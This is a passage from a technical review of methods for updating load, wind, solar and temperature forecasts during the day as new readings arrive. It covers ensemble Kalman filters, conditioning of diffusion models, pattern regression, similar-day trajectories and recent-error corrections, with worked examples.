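Potthast and Welzbacher tested how much this matters on the Lorenz 1963 system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. They set one parameter to 10 to generate the truth and to 12 for the forecasts, so the forecasting model was wrong in a known way. Over the first 10 to 15 updates, shifting the original ensemble was almost as good as a full filter that ran the model again after every observation. Then the original ensemble drifted too far from the truth, and the shifted forecast developed very large errors. In 250 repetitions with 25 updates, the shifted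 forecast was still more accurate than the forecast without updates in nearly every case, although the full filter was often better. The difference between the shifted forecast and the full filter almost disappeared when observations were four times as frequent, which left less time for nonlinear effects between them.

### Repeated updates in a 40-variable system

*Exploring Ultra Rapid Data Assimilation Based on Ensemble Transform Kalman Filter* (Kawasaki, Okazaki and colleagues, 2025) examines the same update in the Lorenz 1996 system, in which 40 variables stand for a weather quantity at 40 points around a circle of latitude. It shows that the product formula holds approximately for nonlinear models, as long as the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. Using ten-member ensembles, Kawasaki and colleagues ran the model for 32 days without interruption from each of 293 separate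 starting points. They then updated this baseline forecast every six hours with observations of all 40 variables, which had an error standard deviation of 1.

The first few updates improved the forecast for the next step, but the gain shrank with each further update until the forecast was hardly better than the baseline. At longer horizons, errors grew sharply regardless of the update time, and the updated forecast became much worse than the baseline. The ensemble spread collapsed as these errors grew, so the ensemble was narrowest when it was least accurate.

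Kawasaki and colleagues trace the collapse to the product of the weight matrices. As more matrices are multiplied, the columns of the product become more alike. Each column holds the weights for one new trajectory, so the new trajectories also become alike. They also suggest that weighted sums of chaotic trajectories may be states that the system itself could never reach, which would explain the errors at long horizons. They think the collapse probably depends on the number of multiplications, not on the 32 days. If so, it could also affect forecasters who update every five minutes, since they would have made 144 multiplications by noon.

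Localisation remained necessary. A wide localisation scale worked best for the early updates and a narrow one for the later ones. The standard forms of inflation did not help much:

| Treatment | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative inflation | Multiplies the deviations by a fixed number | Little effect; a factor of 1, meaning no inflation, was best |
| Relaxation to prior spread | Rescales the updated spread towards the spread before the update | Errors rose sharply, and some runs became unstable |
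| Relaxation to prior perturbations | Blends the updated deviations with those before the update | Better, but the best blend rose from 0.2 to 1.0 as updates accumulated |
| Relaxation to baseline perturbations | Blends the deviations after all updates so far with those of the baseline | Best; the best blend stayed between 0 and 0.3 |

Multiplying the deviations widens the ensemble but leaves the columns of the weight matrix as similar as before. Rescaling the spread breaks the rule that each column sums to one. Blending with the baseline works because the baseline trajectories are still distinct. In the three-period day, a blend of 0.3 would raise the noon standard deviation after the morning reading from 1.19 to 1.27.

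Kawasaki and colleagues added a second relaxation for longer horizons. At each step further ahead, they blend the whole update, including the shift of the mean, with 10% of the baseline forecast, so only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the update remains after ten steps. With both relaxations, the forecast for the next step was clearly better than the baseline at every update time, and the spread roughly matched the error. At longer horizons, accuracy quickly returned to that of the baseline but did not fall below it, so the benefit was limited to short horizons.

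The experiment used the same equations to produce the truth and the forecasts, which made it easier than real forecasting in one respect. Kawasaki and colleagues warn that biases in a real weather model could reduce the benefit.

### Choosing which observations to use

A reading from a faulty meter can make an updated forecast worse than the original. *Preemptive Ensemble Forecast Sensitivity to Observations* (Kawasaki and Kotsuki, 2026) presents a way to find such readings without running the model again. The method compares the squared error of the forecast with and without a set of observations, and divides the difference among the individual readings. A negative share means the reading reduced the error.

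The main experiment again used the 40-variable system and ten members. The forecasts already used observations at 32 points, and new observations then became available at the other eight. At two of these eight points, the real error standard deviation was 2, but the update assumed 0.5. The method identified the observations at both points as harmful at every horizon from six hours to seven days. Using all eight new observations made the forecast worse than using none, but using only the other six made it substantially better.

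Kawasaki and Kotsuki then compared shifting the existing ensemble with rerunning the model from the updated state, using the same six observations. The errors were nearly the same for about two days. After that, rerunning the model gave smaller errors, but the shifted forecast was still more accurate than the one without the new observations. A variant that takes less computation leaves the weights for the spread unchanged and only removes the effect of the faulty readings on the mean. It was slightly less accurate at the start and about as good later.

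The method works only once the weather outcome is known, so it can't reject a reading as it arrives, but a forecaster could use it to find meters whose readings made forecasts worse on previous days. The result still depends on what the forecast is checked against. In a separate test with observations at all 40 points, a faulty reading looked helpful when the forecast was checked only six hours later against the system's own analysis, which was built from the same observations, including the faulty ones. The faulty readings were also easy to find because their errors were four times as large as the update assumed. A small constant bias would probably be harder to detect.

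Shifting the samples saves the computation of rerunning the model, but reruns now need less of it. Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, replaced the physics-based model behind a 20-member ensemble with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model that needs a small fraction of the computation. They ran a forecast and update every six hours for a month, using real observations that included satellite data. The ensemble's spread stayed close to that of the physics-based version. Forecasts that relied on the GraphCast ensemble's covariances had lower errors, except near the top of the model's atmosphere. With so little computation per run, a centre could run a new ensemble after each update, which would avoid both the linear approximation and the long matrix products.

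### Generative models that produce whole days

Neural networks can also generate sampled days. A normalising flow turns random noise into a day through a series of invertible steps, so it can calculate the density of any complete day. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from corrupted days, then generates a new day by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Both represent a joint distribution, so in principle the forecaster can condition them on the morning's observations. This is easy with the variational autoencoder behind the Living Forecast because its decoder outputs Gaussians, but flows and diffusion models generally have no formula for the conditional distribution.

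A flow gives only the density of complete days, but conditioning on the morning also requires the density of the morning alone, which is the denominator of Bayes' rule. *Composing Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems* (2020) proves that, for a common type of flow, sampling from the conditional distribution is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP, for which no one knows an efficient algorithm. This holds even for approximate sampling if the trajectories must match the observed values exactly. The theorem is about the worst case, and conditional sampling may be much easier for a flow trained on load curves. Still, the result is a reason to allow for some reading error, which real meters have anyway.

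A Markov chain can avoid computing the denominator. It starts from a complete day with the observed morning, proposes small random changes to the afternoon, and accepts or rejects each one based on the ratio of the two complete days' densities. The denominator is the same for both days, so it cancels. In the three-period example with a morning of 13, the afternoon (14, 13) is 6.6 times as likely as (12, 11). The chain always accepts a move from the less likely afternoon to the more likely one, and accepts the reverse move with a probability of 1/6.6 = 15%. *Projected Latent Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2020) develops such a chain for flows and proves that it converges to the exact conditional distribution.

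Another option is to generate many days and keep or weight those that match the morning. This works with any model, but it brings back the problem of effective sample size. In the example, about one sampled day in 77 has a morning within 0.1 gigawatts of 13, and about one in 1,200 also has a noon value within 0.1 of 14. If each further hour divided the number of matches by 16, as noon does, matching twelve hourly readings would require more than 10¹⁵ samples. In *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) prove that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, some diffusion models generate samples quickly but take an impractically long time to condition by any method. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, generating samples and discarding the mismatches is close to the best possible method for those models, which are again worst cases.

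### Steering a diffusion model towards the readings

Guided sampling is the usual approximation for diffusion models. At each step the network estimates the direction in which a noisy day becomes more plausible, which is the gradient of the log density. By Bayes' rule, the direction for a day that also has to fit the readings y has two parts:

gradient of log p(xₜ | y) = gradient of log p(xₜ) + gradient of log p(y | xₜ)

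Here xₜ is the day's load with noise of level t added. The network supplies the first part. The second part pulls the day towards the readings. It has no simple formula because the forecaster knows how a reading relates to the true load, but not how it relates to a noisy version, which could have come from many different clean days.

Diffusion posterior sampling, an approximation that *EnJoi* (2026) and *DAISI* (2025) describe for weather and similar systems, fills this gap with the network's estimate of the clean day. It adjusts the noisy day to reduce the mismatch between that estimate and the readings. The network cleans all hours together, so its estimate for the morning depends partly on the noisy values for noon and evening. Reducing the morning mismatch therefore also changes the forecast for the remaining hours.

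This approximation treats the guess as certain, so the pull towards the readings is too strong. In the three-period example, if we use only the noisy morning value at a step where the clean deviation and the noise have equal weight, the best guess of the clean value has a variance of 0.8. If the reading error has a variance of 1, the mismatch should have a variance of 1.8, but the approximation uses 1, so the pull is 1.8 times too strong. With a more accurate meter, whose error variance is 0.1, the pull is 9 times too strong. The excess is larger earlier in the process, where there is more noise. *EnJoi* describes a common correction, which adds an estimate of the guess's variance to the variance of the reading error. This correction is exact for a Gaussian forecast.

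Kollovieh and colleagues applied guided sampling to time series in a model called TSDiff. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that the network is trained on complete stretches of data and uses the observed values only when it generates a forecast. *Quantile-Guided Diffusion for Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) writes the method with a mask that is 1 for observed hours and 0 for hours still to come. To update a 9 a.m. forecast at 10 a.m., the forecaster changes one entry of the mask and generates new samples, without retraining. *DynG-Diff* (2026) keeps the same formula but gives the observations different weights depending on the current state of the series.

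These methods also multiply the pull by a strength the user chooses. The strength that works best may not match the meter's real accuracy, so the spread of the revised samples may be wrong even if the samples look realistic. A forecaster would have to check the spread on past days, for instance with PIT values at each update time.

Guidance can also add new observations, without further training, to a diffusion model that already takes other inputs, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Spatiotemporal Super-Resolution Data Assimilation with Diffusion Models* (2026). For a load forecast, the network could take the weather forecast as an input, and guidance could add the morning's readings.

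Some designs avoid the problem. TimeGrad, an early diffusion model for forecasting, generates one time step after another, each given the steps before it, so the forecaster can enter the observed hours and let the model generate the rest. CSDI, built to fill gaps in data, is trained to complete a series from whichever values are present. A forecaster who expects to revise during the day can choose such a design. For a network already in use that generates the whole day at once, the options are to weight its samples or guide them.

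## Completing the day from similar past days

Some models give only a single number for each hour, with no joint distribution or samples. The forecaster can usually still learn how the hours depend on each other from an archive of complete past days. One method describes each past day as a combination of a few typical patterns and estimates from the morning how strong each pattern is today. Another finds past days whose mornings resemble today's and uses their afternoons as the forecast.

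### Reducing each day to a few patterns

Call centres have a practical reason to revise forecasts, because managers can send staff home early or call in extra people. Shen and Huang (2008), in *Forecasting Time Series of Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, used the calls to a bank in the north-eastern United States, counted every quarter-hour from 7:00 to midnight. Each day is then a profile of 68 numbers, which they approximated as a weighted sum of K patterns:

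profile of day i = βᵢ₁ f₁ + βᵢ₂ f₂ + … + βᵢ_K f_K

The patterns f are the same for every day, and only the weights β, called scores, change. The first pattern was roughly the average day, and the others were contrasts between different times of day. Four patterns were enough, so Shen and Huang had four series to forecast instead of 68. To forecast the next day, they predicted each score from its value the day before and the day of the week.

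During the day, the forecaster estimates today's scores again. In the least-squares form of the method, the new scores minimise:

Σⱼ (xⱼ − Σₖ βₖ fⱼₖ)² + ω Σₖ (βₖ − β̂ₖ)²

Here j runs over the observed periods, xⱼ is the reading and β̂ₖ is the day-ahead forecast of score k. The first term measures how well the patterns fit the morning. The second is a penalty for moving away from the day-ahead scores. Without it, a few morning readings could produce wild scores, since two patterns may look alike until noon and differ afterwards. The solution is:

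β = (FᵀF + ωI)⁻¹ (Fᵀx + ωβ̂)

F contains the observed part of each pattern. Multiplying the new scores by the unobserved parts of the patterns gives the forecast for the remaining hours.

In the three-period day, the revised forecast is the day-ahead forecast plus b times a single pattern, (1, 1, 1)/√3, which is equal in all periods. After a morning surprise of 3, the change in the pattern's score is the b that minimises (3 − 0.577b)² + ωb².

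| ω | Change in score | Noon forecast | Evening forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.20 | 15 | 14 |
| 1/9 | 3.90 | 14.25 | 13.25 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 12.75 | 11.75 |
| Very large | 0 | 12 | 11 |

### Why the penalty amounts to conditioning

Suppose that each reading equals the sum of the patterns plus an independent normal error with variance σ², and that each of today's scores is normal around its day-ahead forecast with variance v. By Bayes' rule, minus the logarithm of the density of the scores given the morning is, apart from a constant:

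(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (xⱼ − Σₖ βₖ fⱼₖ)² + (1/2v) Σₖ (βₖ − β̂ₖ)²

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the penalised objective with ω = σ²/v. The scores that minimise it are the most probable ones, which for a Gaussian are also the mean. Penalised regression is therefore Gaussian conditioning with the day-ahead forecast as the mean and vFFᵀ + σ²I as the covariance matrix, where F now covers the whole day. With v = 9 and σ² = 1, this is the matrix from the earlier one-pattern example, whose gain of 3/4 moves the forecast by 2.25, as in the second row of the table. Bölat and Tindemans use the same form of matrix but let the strength differ between patterns.

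A single ω implies that all the day-ahead scores are equally uncertain. Shen and Huang make this more plausible by putting the score series on a common scale. They choose ω by testing which value forecasts best on earlier days, so it need not equal the ratio of the variances.

To get a distribution, they add randomly drawn past forecast errors to the day-ahead scores and solve the penalised problem again for each draw, with the same morning readings. Under the Gaussian assumptions, this distribution is too narrow because the draws leave out the error in the readings, as in an ensemble Kalman update that ignores that error. In the example, the standard deviation of the revised score would be 0.75 instead of 1.5.

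### Call counts and staffing

The number of calls in a quarter-hour varies by chance even if the underlying rate is known. The usual model is the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The square root of a Poisson count is approximately normal with variance 1/4 whatever the rate, so the least-squares form works well on square roots. For staffing, however, managers need the rate, not the count. Shen and Huang therefore replaced the squared errors with the Poisson negative log-likelihood:

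Σⱼ (λⱼ − yⱼ log λⱼ) + ω Σₖ (βₖ − β̂ₖ)², with √λⱼ = Σₖ βₖ fⱼₖ

Here yⱼ is the number of calls and λⱼ is the rate. This problem has no one-step solution, so the algorithm approximates it by a weighted least-squares problem around the current scores, solves that, and repeats until the scores stop changing.

The data cover 200 ordinary weekdays in 2003. Shen and Huang forecast each of the last 50 days from the 150 days before it. They converted the forecast rates into the number of agents needed if a call takes five minutes and about 22% of callers have to wait. They then compared this with the number the actual calls would have required. The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE) after noon, measured in agents, for forecasts updated at 10:00 and at noon.

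| Method | 10:00, mean day | 10:00, median day | Noon, mean day | Noon, median day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern forecast, no update | 18.03 | 14.29 | 18.03 | 14.29 |
| A multiplicative day-ahead model, rescaled by the ratio of actual to forecast calls so far | 19.02 | 15.49 | 16.17 | 13.04 |
| Pattern forecast, penalised update | 17.19 | 14.81 | 15.41 | 12.87 |

The noon update reduced the mean error by 14.5%. The 10:00 update reduced it by less than 5% and made the median slightly worse, which suggests that its benefit came from a few days with very large errors. One such day was 2 September, the day after Labor Day, when far more people called than the day-ahead forecast had predicted. The unrevised 95% intervals for staffing that day missed the required number of agents in more than half of the periods. The intervals revised at 10:00 almost always contained it, and their average width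 was 49.7 agents, down from 84.9. Shen and Huang report widths for this day only.

### Treating the day as a curve

Statisticians also treat each day as a smooth curve instead of a list of numbers. Goldberg, Ritov and Mandelbaum (2010), in *The Best Linear Unbiased Estimator for Continuation of a Function*, extend the conditional mean formula to curves. They prove that the extended formula still gives the best linear unbiased prediction, and that the predicted curve joins smoothly onto the observed part when there is no noise. They apply it to call numbers and workload at a bank's call centre. They model days as independent, so the prediction starts from the average past day. A forecaster with a good day-ahead forecast would do better to apply the formula to that forecast's errors.

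*Functional time series forecasting with dynamic updating* (Shang, 2016) proposes two other ways to update a forecast of air pollution in Graz, Austria, using 182 daily curves of half-hourly readings. The first, block moving, redefines when the day starts. At 10:00, the forecaster cuts the whole archive into complete blocks that run from 10:00 to 10:00 and forecasts the next block, whose first 14 hours are the rest of today. The only data lost are the first ten hours of the archive. The second, functional linear regression, reduces the morning and afternoon parts of past days to separate sets of scores and predicts the afternoon scores from the morning ones by least squares. With one observed period and one remaining period, the regression slope is the usual gain. *Intraday forecasts of a volatility index* (2018) applies this kind of dynamic updating to financial data.

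Unusual days in the archive can distort the patterns. Shang identifies ten outliers among the 182 days in Graz, including 31 December and 1 January. In simulations with 500 past days, adding 25 outliers raised the typical absolute error of the next day's forecast from 0.77 to 1.18. With a robust version that gives outlying days less weight, the error with outliers was 1.04.

### Finding similar days

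Sums of a few smooth patterns describe wind power poorly because output can stay at zero or full capacity for long periods. Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski instead keep the complete curves from past days. Each record in their database pairs the day-ahead forecast for one site on one day with the actual output, both as a share of capacity. Each forecast is a single curve, and the method adds a probability distribution.

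To revise a forecast, the method calculates three distances between today and every record:

- **Output so far:** the root mean squared difference between the two partial days, with the most recent readings counting most.
- **Day-ahead forecast:** the same measure for the two forecasts over the full day, with the hours around the update time counting most.
- **Season:** the difference in the sun's height, approximated by a sine curve over the year, so that a day in March is close to one in September.

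Each distance has its own weight, and the method ranks records by their largest weighted distance, r, so a record has to be close in all three respects to rank well. It takes the records with the smallest r, anywhere from 150 to several thousand, and keeps the 150 from the nearest sites. Each of these gets a weight proportional to exp(−r).

The next table shows a simplified version for the three-period day, with equal weights and no season. Today's forecast is 10, 12 and 11, and the morning reading is 13.

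| Past day | Forecast | Actual | Distance between mornings | Distance between forecasts | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 12, 12 | 13, 15, 14 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| B | 11, 12, 11 | 12.5, 13, 11 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| C | 13, 15, 14 | 13, 15, 13.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 10, 12, 11 | 9, 11, 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The two closest days, A and B, average 14 at noon and 12.5 in the evening. Day C had the same morning value as today, but its forecaster expected that value, so it gives no information about what follows a surprise. Day D had the same forecast as today but the opposite surprise.

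*Localization processes for functional data analysis* (2020) also reconstructs partly observed curves from their nearest neighbours. It assumes that which parts of a curve are missing does not depend on the curve's values. An update time fixed in advance satisfies this assumption. Meters that tend to fail in storms violate it, because the complete days in the archive are calmer than the incomplete ones.

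### Blending with the day-ahead forecast

The afternoon of each neighbour is not used entirely as it is. Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski blend it with that neighbour's own day-ahead forecast:

trajectory = (1 − δ) × actual output + δ × day-ahead forecast

The blending weight δ starts at zero at the update time and rises towards a maximum, which reduces the neighbour's forecast error for later hours. The tuned maximum for wind was 10% for a 6am update, 20% for noon and zero for 6pm. After a noon update, δ reaches only 17% by midnight. Blending would change an output of exactly zero to a small positive number, so the method leaves some trajectories unblended. It is more likely to do this for trajectories that spend a long time at zero or full capacity.

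### Accuracy for Texas wind farms

The main test used simulated output for 187 wind farms in Texas at five-minute resolution, with forecasts from the European weather centre's ensemble. The 2017 data, about 68,000 records, served as the archive, and the test covered ten farms in 2018.

Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski compared their method with two baselines. One is an ARIMA model, a standard time-series model that predicts from the series' own past values, combined with a regular daily cycle. It never sees the weather-based forecast. The other is the re-anchored day-ahead forecast, which adds a shrinking share of the latest error to the original forecast:

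revised forecast at time s = original forecast at s + exp(−0.231 (s − t)) × (output at t − forecast at t)

Here t is the update time in hours, so the correction halves every three hours. If output at noon is 10 percentage points above its forecast, the baseline adds 5 points to the 3pm forecast and 2.5 to the 6pm forecast. To produce a distribution, it adds each of 1,000 error curves drawn at random from past days to the corrected forecast and cuts off values below zero or above capacity.

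The next table shows the RMSE over the rest of the day, as a percentage of capacity, and the largest PIT deviation in any two-hour window. Within a window, the deviation is the largest gap between a level and the share of PIT values below it. A deviation of 0.05 means that a stated probability was off by up to 5 percentage points.

| Method | RMSE, 6am | RMSE, noon | RMSE, 6pm | PIT deviation, 6am | PIT deviation, noon | PIT deviation, 6pm |
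|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, weighted mean | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.031 |
| Neighbours, weighted median | 13.2 | 14.4 | 14.0 | as above | as above | as above |
| Re-anchored day-ahead forecast | 14.3 | 14.8 | 15.9 | 0.087 | 0.098 | 0.052 |
| ARIMA | 24.9 | 21.7 | 20.6 | 0.193 | 0.185 | 0.214 |

The large advantage over ARIMA comes mostly from using a weather forecast. Against the re-anchored forecast, the weighted mean of the neighbours had an 8% lower error at 6am and 13% lower at 6pm, but at noon the two were practically equal. That baseline's rate of decay was fixed in advance, and tuning it might have narrowed the gap. The clearer benefit is in calibration, where the neighbours' deviations were about half as large. The baseline draws its errors from all past days alike, so its spread can't adapt to the current day.

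### Bands for the whole trajectory

A band made of the neighbours' 5% and 95% quantiles at each moment suits single readings but often fails to contain the whole remaining path. Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski therefore also build bands from whole trajectories. The "depth" band ranks each trajectory by how much of the time it lies between pairs of others, keeps the most central ones, and runs from their minimum to their maximum. The "projection" band is built similarly from the trajectories closest to the weighted mean. They use other sites to tune how many trajectories to keep.

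The table shows how often the complete remaining path stayed inside a band meant to contain it 90% of the time. The ranges cover the results across the different update times.

| Test | Pointwise quantiles | Projection band | Depth band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farms | 28–51% | 68–82% | 74–88% |
| Solar plants | 23–24% | 27–46% | 62–72% |
| Wind regions | 32–54% | 69–83% | 76–86% |

Bands built from trajectories are much better, but none reaches 90% coverage, even when they include all 150 neighbours. The paths that fall outside these widest bands leave the range of the neighbours, so a wider band would need more or better neighbours.

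In the paper's wind farm results, the two trajectory bands do 4 to 7% worse on the interval score, which penalises both width and misses. That figure understates the difference, because the number of trajectories kept changes from one score to the next. For solar plants at 10am, the depth band used 80% of the neighbours for the interval score, 60% for coverage of individual readings and all of them for coverage of whole paths. An operator has to choose one band, so can't get all three results at once.

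### Solar plants and real wind regions

The solar test covered 211 simulated plants and used only daylight hours. The RMSE of the weighted mean fell from 14.2% of capacity for an update at 10am to 10.1% for one at 2pm. PIT deviations were at most 0.042 up to 3pm, but rose to 0.095 between 3pm and 4pm for the 10am update, because output must fall to zero at sunset. Tuning gave the day-ahead forecast almost no weight in the choice of neighbours. By 2pm, the season mattered nearly as much as the day's output so far. On one August afternoon, passing clouds caused sudden drops in output. A few of the neighbours included such drops, but the day-ahead forecast did not.

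The regional test used real output and 48-hour forecasts from the Texas grid operator for five wind regions, with 2023 and 2024 as the archive and 2025 as the test year. The RMSE of the weighted mean fell from 12.8% of capacity with 12 hours observed to 8.6% with 36 hours observed. In an example for the North region, updated at noon, PIT deviations were 0.027 for the first 18 hours ahead and 0.018 for the next 18.

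This version blends the neighbours with the operator's latest forecast, reissued during the day, instead of with their own old forecasts. The maximum weight on that forecast was 62% for the update after 12 hours, which means part of the accuracy comes from new weather information. The paper gives no baseline scores for the solar and regional tests, so it is hard to tell how much the neighbours contributed.

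### Where the tests are easier than real use

Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski removed the bias of the day-ahead forecasts before using them. They fitted a straight line from forecast to actual output for every site, year and five-minute slot, including those in 2018, the test year. The correction therefore uses outcomes that a real forecaster would not yet have seen. They call this a deliberate idealisation, arguing that operators continually recalibrate their forecasts and so know the current bias approximately.

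The method depends heavily on the correction. Tuning it on uncorrected forecasts instead of corrected ones lowered the weight on similarity between forecasts from 21.8 to 1.4 at 6am and from 11.4 to 0.2 at noon, while the weight on the day's output so far was fixed at 40. With biased forecasts, the best neighbours were therefore mostly days with a similar morning.

They tuned the method's five main settings on ten farms in 2018 and tested it on ten others in the same year. Farms in one state share much of their weather, so the tuning data already reflected the weather on many of the test days. They also chose the settings to minimise both the PIT deviation and the RMSE, but did not tune the two baselines this way. The low PIT deviations in 2018 may therefore somewhat overstate how well calibrated the method is. A test on a later year, with the settings and the bias correction fixed beforehand,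 would be more convincing.

### When too few past days are similar

The size of the archive matters much more here than for methods based on patterns. Shen and Huang's method could work with 150 days because it had to estimate only four patterns and their scores. If the forecaster of the three-period day had a single load series and one year of records, about 24 mornings would fall within half a gigawatt of 13, and about 7 of those days would also have a noon value within half a gigawatt of 14. Requiring a similar forecast and season as well could leave none. The Texas study avoids this by pooling 187 farms, which a forecaster of one region's load can't do. In the regional test, the neighbours of a February day in the North region included days from all twelve months, and nearly half came from the region to its west.

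Pooling sites adds more records than distinct days. If ten neighbouring farms had a similar morning on the same past date, they contribute ten trajectories but only one weather situation.

A low effective sample size for the 150 weights gives some warning that the day is unusual. At one farm on 23 April, the effective sample size was close to 150, and the afternoon forecast hardly changed after 11am. On 26 June it was far lower, and the selected trajectories had no common trend. The 60% bands were wider, reflecting how unusual the day was, and each new reading kept changing the forecast into the evening.

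However, like the weights of a mixture, the effective sample size can't show that every candidate fits badly. The search always returns 150 trajectories, and if all are equally far from today, the effective sample size is at its maximum even if that distance is large. The distance r to the closest neighbour would reveal a bad fit, so a forecaster should record it with every update and compare it with its usual values.

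## Correcting the forecast by its recent error

Correcting a forecast by its latest error requires much less data than finding similar days, which takes an archive of thousands of records. The forecaster only has to decide how much of that error to carry forward to each remaining hour.

In the three-period day, the morning value was 3 gigawatts above its forecast. The simplest correction adds the full 3 gigawatts to both the noon and evening forecasts. A fading shift adds less to periods further ahead. Regression uses past days to estimate how much of the morning error to add to each later forecast, by fitting a line that predicts that period's error from the morning error. The slope of the line is the gain from Gaussian conditioning, 0.8 for noon and 0.64 for the evening.

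| Correction | Share of the error added to noon, evening | New forecast for noon, evening | Standard deviation of the remaining error at noon, evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 12, 11 | 2, 2 |
| Full shift | 1, 1 | 15, 14 | 1.26, 1.70 |
| Shift that halves with each period | 0.5, 0.25 | 13.5, 11.75 | 1.34, 1.72 |
| Regression | 0.8, 0.64 | 14.4, 12.92 | 1.20, 1.54 |

### How much of the error to carry forward

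One formula produces the whole last column. Suppose the errors in two hours both have mean zero and variance σ², with correlation ρ between them. If e is the latest error and e′ the later one, moving the later forecast by r times e leaves an error of e′ − re. Its variance is:

σ² + r²σ² − 2rρσ² = σ²(1 + r² − 2rρ) = σ²(1 − ρ²) + σ²(r − ρ)²

The term σ²(1 − ρ²) is the variance that remains after conditioning a Gaussian forecast on one observation. The other term is the extra expected squared error from choosing a share other than ρ, so the best share is ρ and the best corrected forecast is the conditional mean. A positive share r improves the forecast only if r is less than 2ρ, so shifting the forecast by the full recent error helps only when the correlation is above one half.

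Both correlations in the example pass that test. At noon, the full shift leaves a variance of 4 × (2 − 1.6) = 1.6, close to the best possible 1.44. In the evening it leaves 2.88, compared with a best possible 2.36. The fading shift does no better in the evening, because its share of 0.25 is about as far below the best share, 0.64, as the full shift's share of 1 is above it. The added variance grows with the square of the error in the share, so a share that is off by 0.1 adds only 1% of the original variance. This is why crude corrections often work well over short horizons.

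If the correlation of 0.8 held between consecutive hours, it would fall to 0.51 after three hours and 0.41 after four. A full shift would then make the forecast worse from the fourth hour on, and would nearly double the error variance at twelve hours. A shift that keeps 90% of its size each hour would start to do harm at the sixth hour. One that keeps only 70% would never do harm, because the share of the error it applies always stays below the correlation. Fading the shift too fast is therefore safer than fading it too slowly. The re-anchored wind forecast that Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski used as a baseline keeps 79% of the shift each hour, which would be almost ideal in this example.

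When the errors at the two hours have different variances, the best share of the earlier error to add is the correlation ρ times the later standard deviation divided by the earlier one. Suppose a solar plant's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 megawatts soon after sunrise and 2 megawatts at noon, with a correlation of 0.5. The best share is then 0.5 × 2 / 0.5 = 2, so adding the morning error only once would correct too little.

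### Tracking a running bias

These corrections use only the latest error. If every hour's error consists of a bias common to the whole day plus an independent part, averaging several errors gives a better estimate of the bias. For example, if the bias has variance 3 and the independent part has variance 1, correcting by the latest error alone leaves an error variance of 1.75 in a later hour, compared with 1.23 when the correction uses the first four errors.

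A Kalman filter updates this average with each reading and stores only the estimated bias and its variance, P:

gain = P / (P + s)

new bias = old bias + gain × (latest error − old bias)

new P = (1 − gain) × P + q

Here s is the variance of the independent part and q is the variance of the bias's drift between readings. Starting from a bias of 0 with P = 3 and no drift, the gain is 0.75, so the morning error of 3 raises the bias to 2.25. If the noon reading is then 2 above its original forecast, the gain is 0.43, the bias falls to 2.14 and the evening forecast becomes 13.14.

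With drift, the gain settles at a constant value, and the filter becomes a weighted average of past errors that gives less weight to older ones. The gain is about 0.10 when the drift variance is a hundredth of s, 0.27 when it is a tenth, and 0.62 when the two are equal. The filter adds the same bias to every remaining hour, so it is in effect a full shift by an averaged error and can worsen the forecast at long horizons in the same way. If the bias decays, the forecaster also has to shrink the correction at longer horizons. The same filter can run from one day to the next for biases that last for days.

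### Widening and narrowing the intervals

A forecaster can also use recent misses to correct the spread. Conformal methods set the width of an interval from the record of past errors, without assuming a distribution. An online version adjusts the width after every reading. For a 90% interval, a simple rule is:

new half-width = old half-width + γ × (miss − 0.1)

The miss is 1 if the reading fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets how fast the interval's width adjusts. With γ = 0.5 gigawatts, each miss widens the interval by 0.45 on either side and each hit narrows it by 0.05. The morning reading of 13 lies just inside its 90% interval of 10 ± 3.29, so the half-width shrinks to 3.24.

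Adding up all the updates shows that, after T readings, the share of misses differs from 10% by exactly the net change in half-width divided by γT, whatever the distribution of the errors. For example, if the half-width has changed by 2 gigawatts over 720 hourly readings, the miss rate is within 0.6 percentage points of 10%.

Over a single day of 24 readings, the same change would allow a gap of 17 points, so the guarantee gives little assurance about this afternoon. It can also hold when the interval is too wide every night and too narrow every evening. A forecast for the evening needs a separate width for each update time, and each width can be adjusted using only one new outcome a day. The rule widens the interval by the same amount however far the reading falls outside it, whereas the Student-t update gives a wider forecast after a larger surprise.

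### Temperature forecasts at 150 sites

Schuhen, Thorarinsdottir and Lenkoski (2019), in *Rapid adjustment and post-processing of temperature forecast trajectories*, used hourly readings to correct forecasts from the UK's national weather service, the Met Office, between model runs, a method they call RAFT. The data cover 150 sites in the UK and Ireland. A 12-member ensemble ran at 03:00, 09:00, 15:00 and 21:00 UTC and gave hourly temperatures for the next 36 hours.

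Schuhen and colleagues first calibrated the ensemble, turning it into a normal distribution for each hour with a mean and variance fitted to the previous 40 days. This alone improved CRPS by around 20%. RAFT then corrects the mean by regression:

predicted error at hour l = α + β × observed error at an earlier hour

Each combination of site, model run and pair of hours has its own α and β, estimated from the 2014 forecasts. The test period was January 2015 to June 2016. The method allows an hour to process each reading, so the last correction for any hour uses the error from two hours before it.

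The correction should start only when the earlier error contains useful information, so each hour being forecast has its own adjustment period. The algorithm works backwards from that hour and stops where β is no longer significantly different from zero. It applies stricter tests to longer gaps and goes back at most 22 hours. For the 03:00 run at Heathrow Airport, midday errors were correlated only with errors in the preceding four or five hours, while errors early the next morning were correlated with those up to 15 to 27 hours before. The forecast 25 hours ahead had an adjustment period of nine hours. Its first correction came 17 hours into the run, and hourly corrections followed until an hour before the forecast time.

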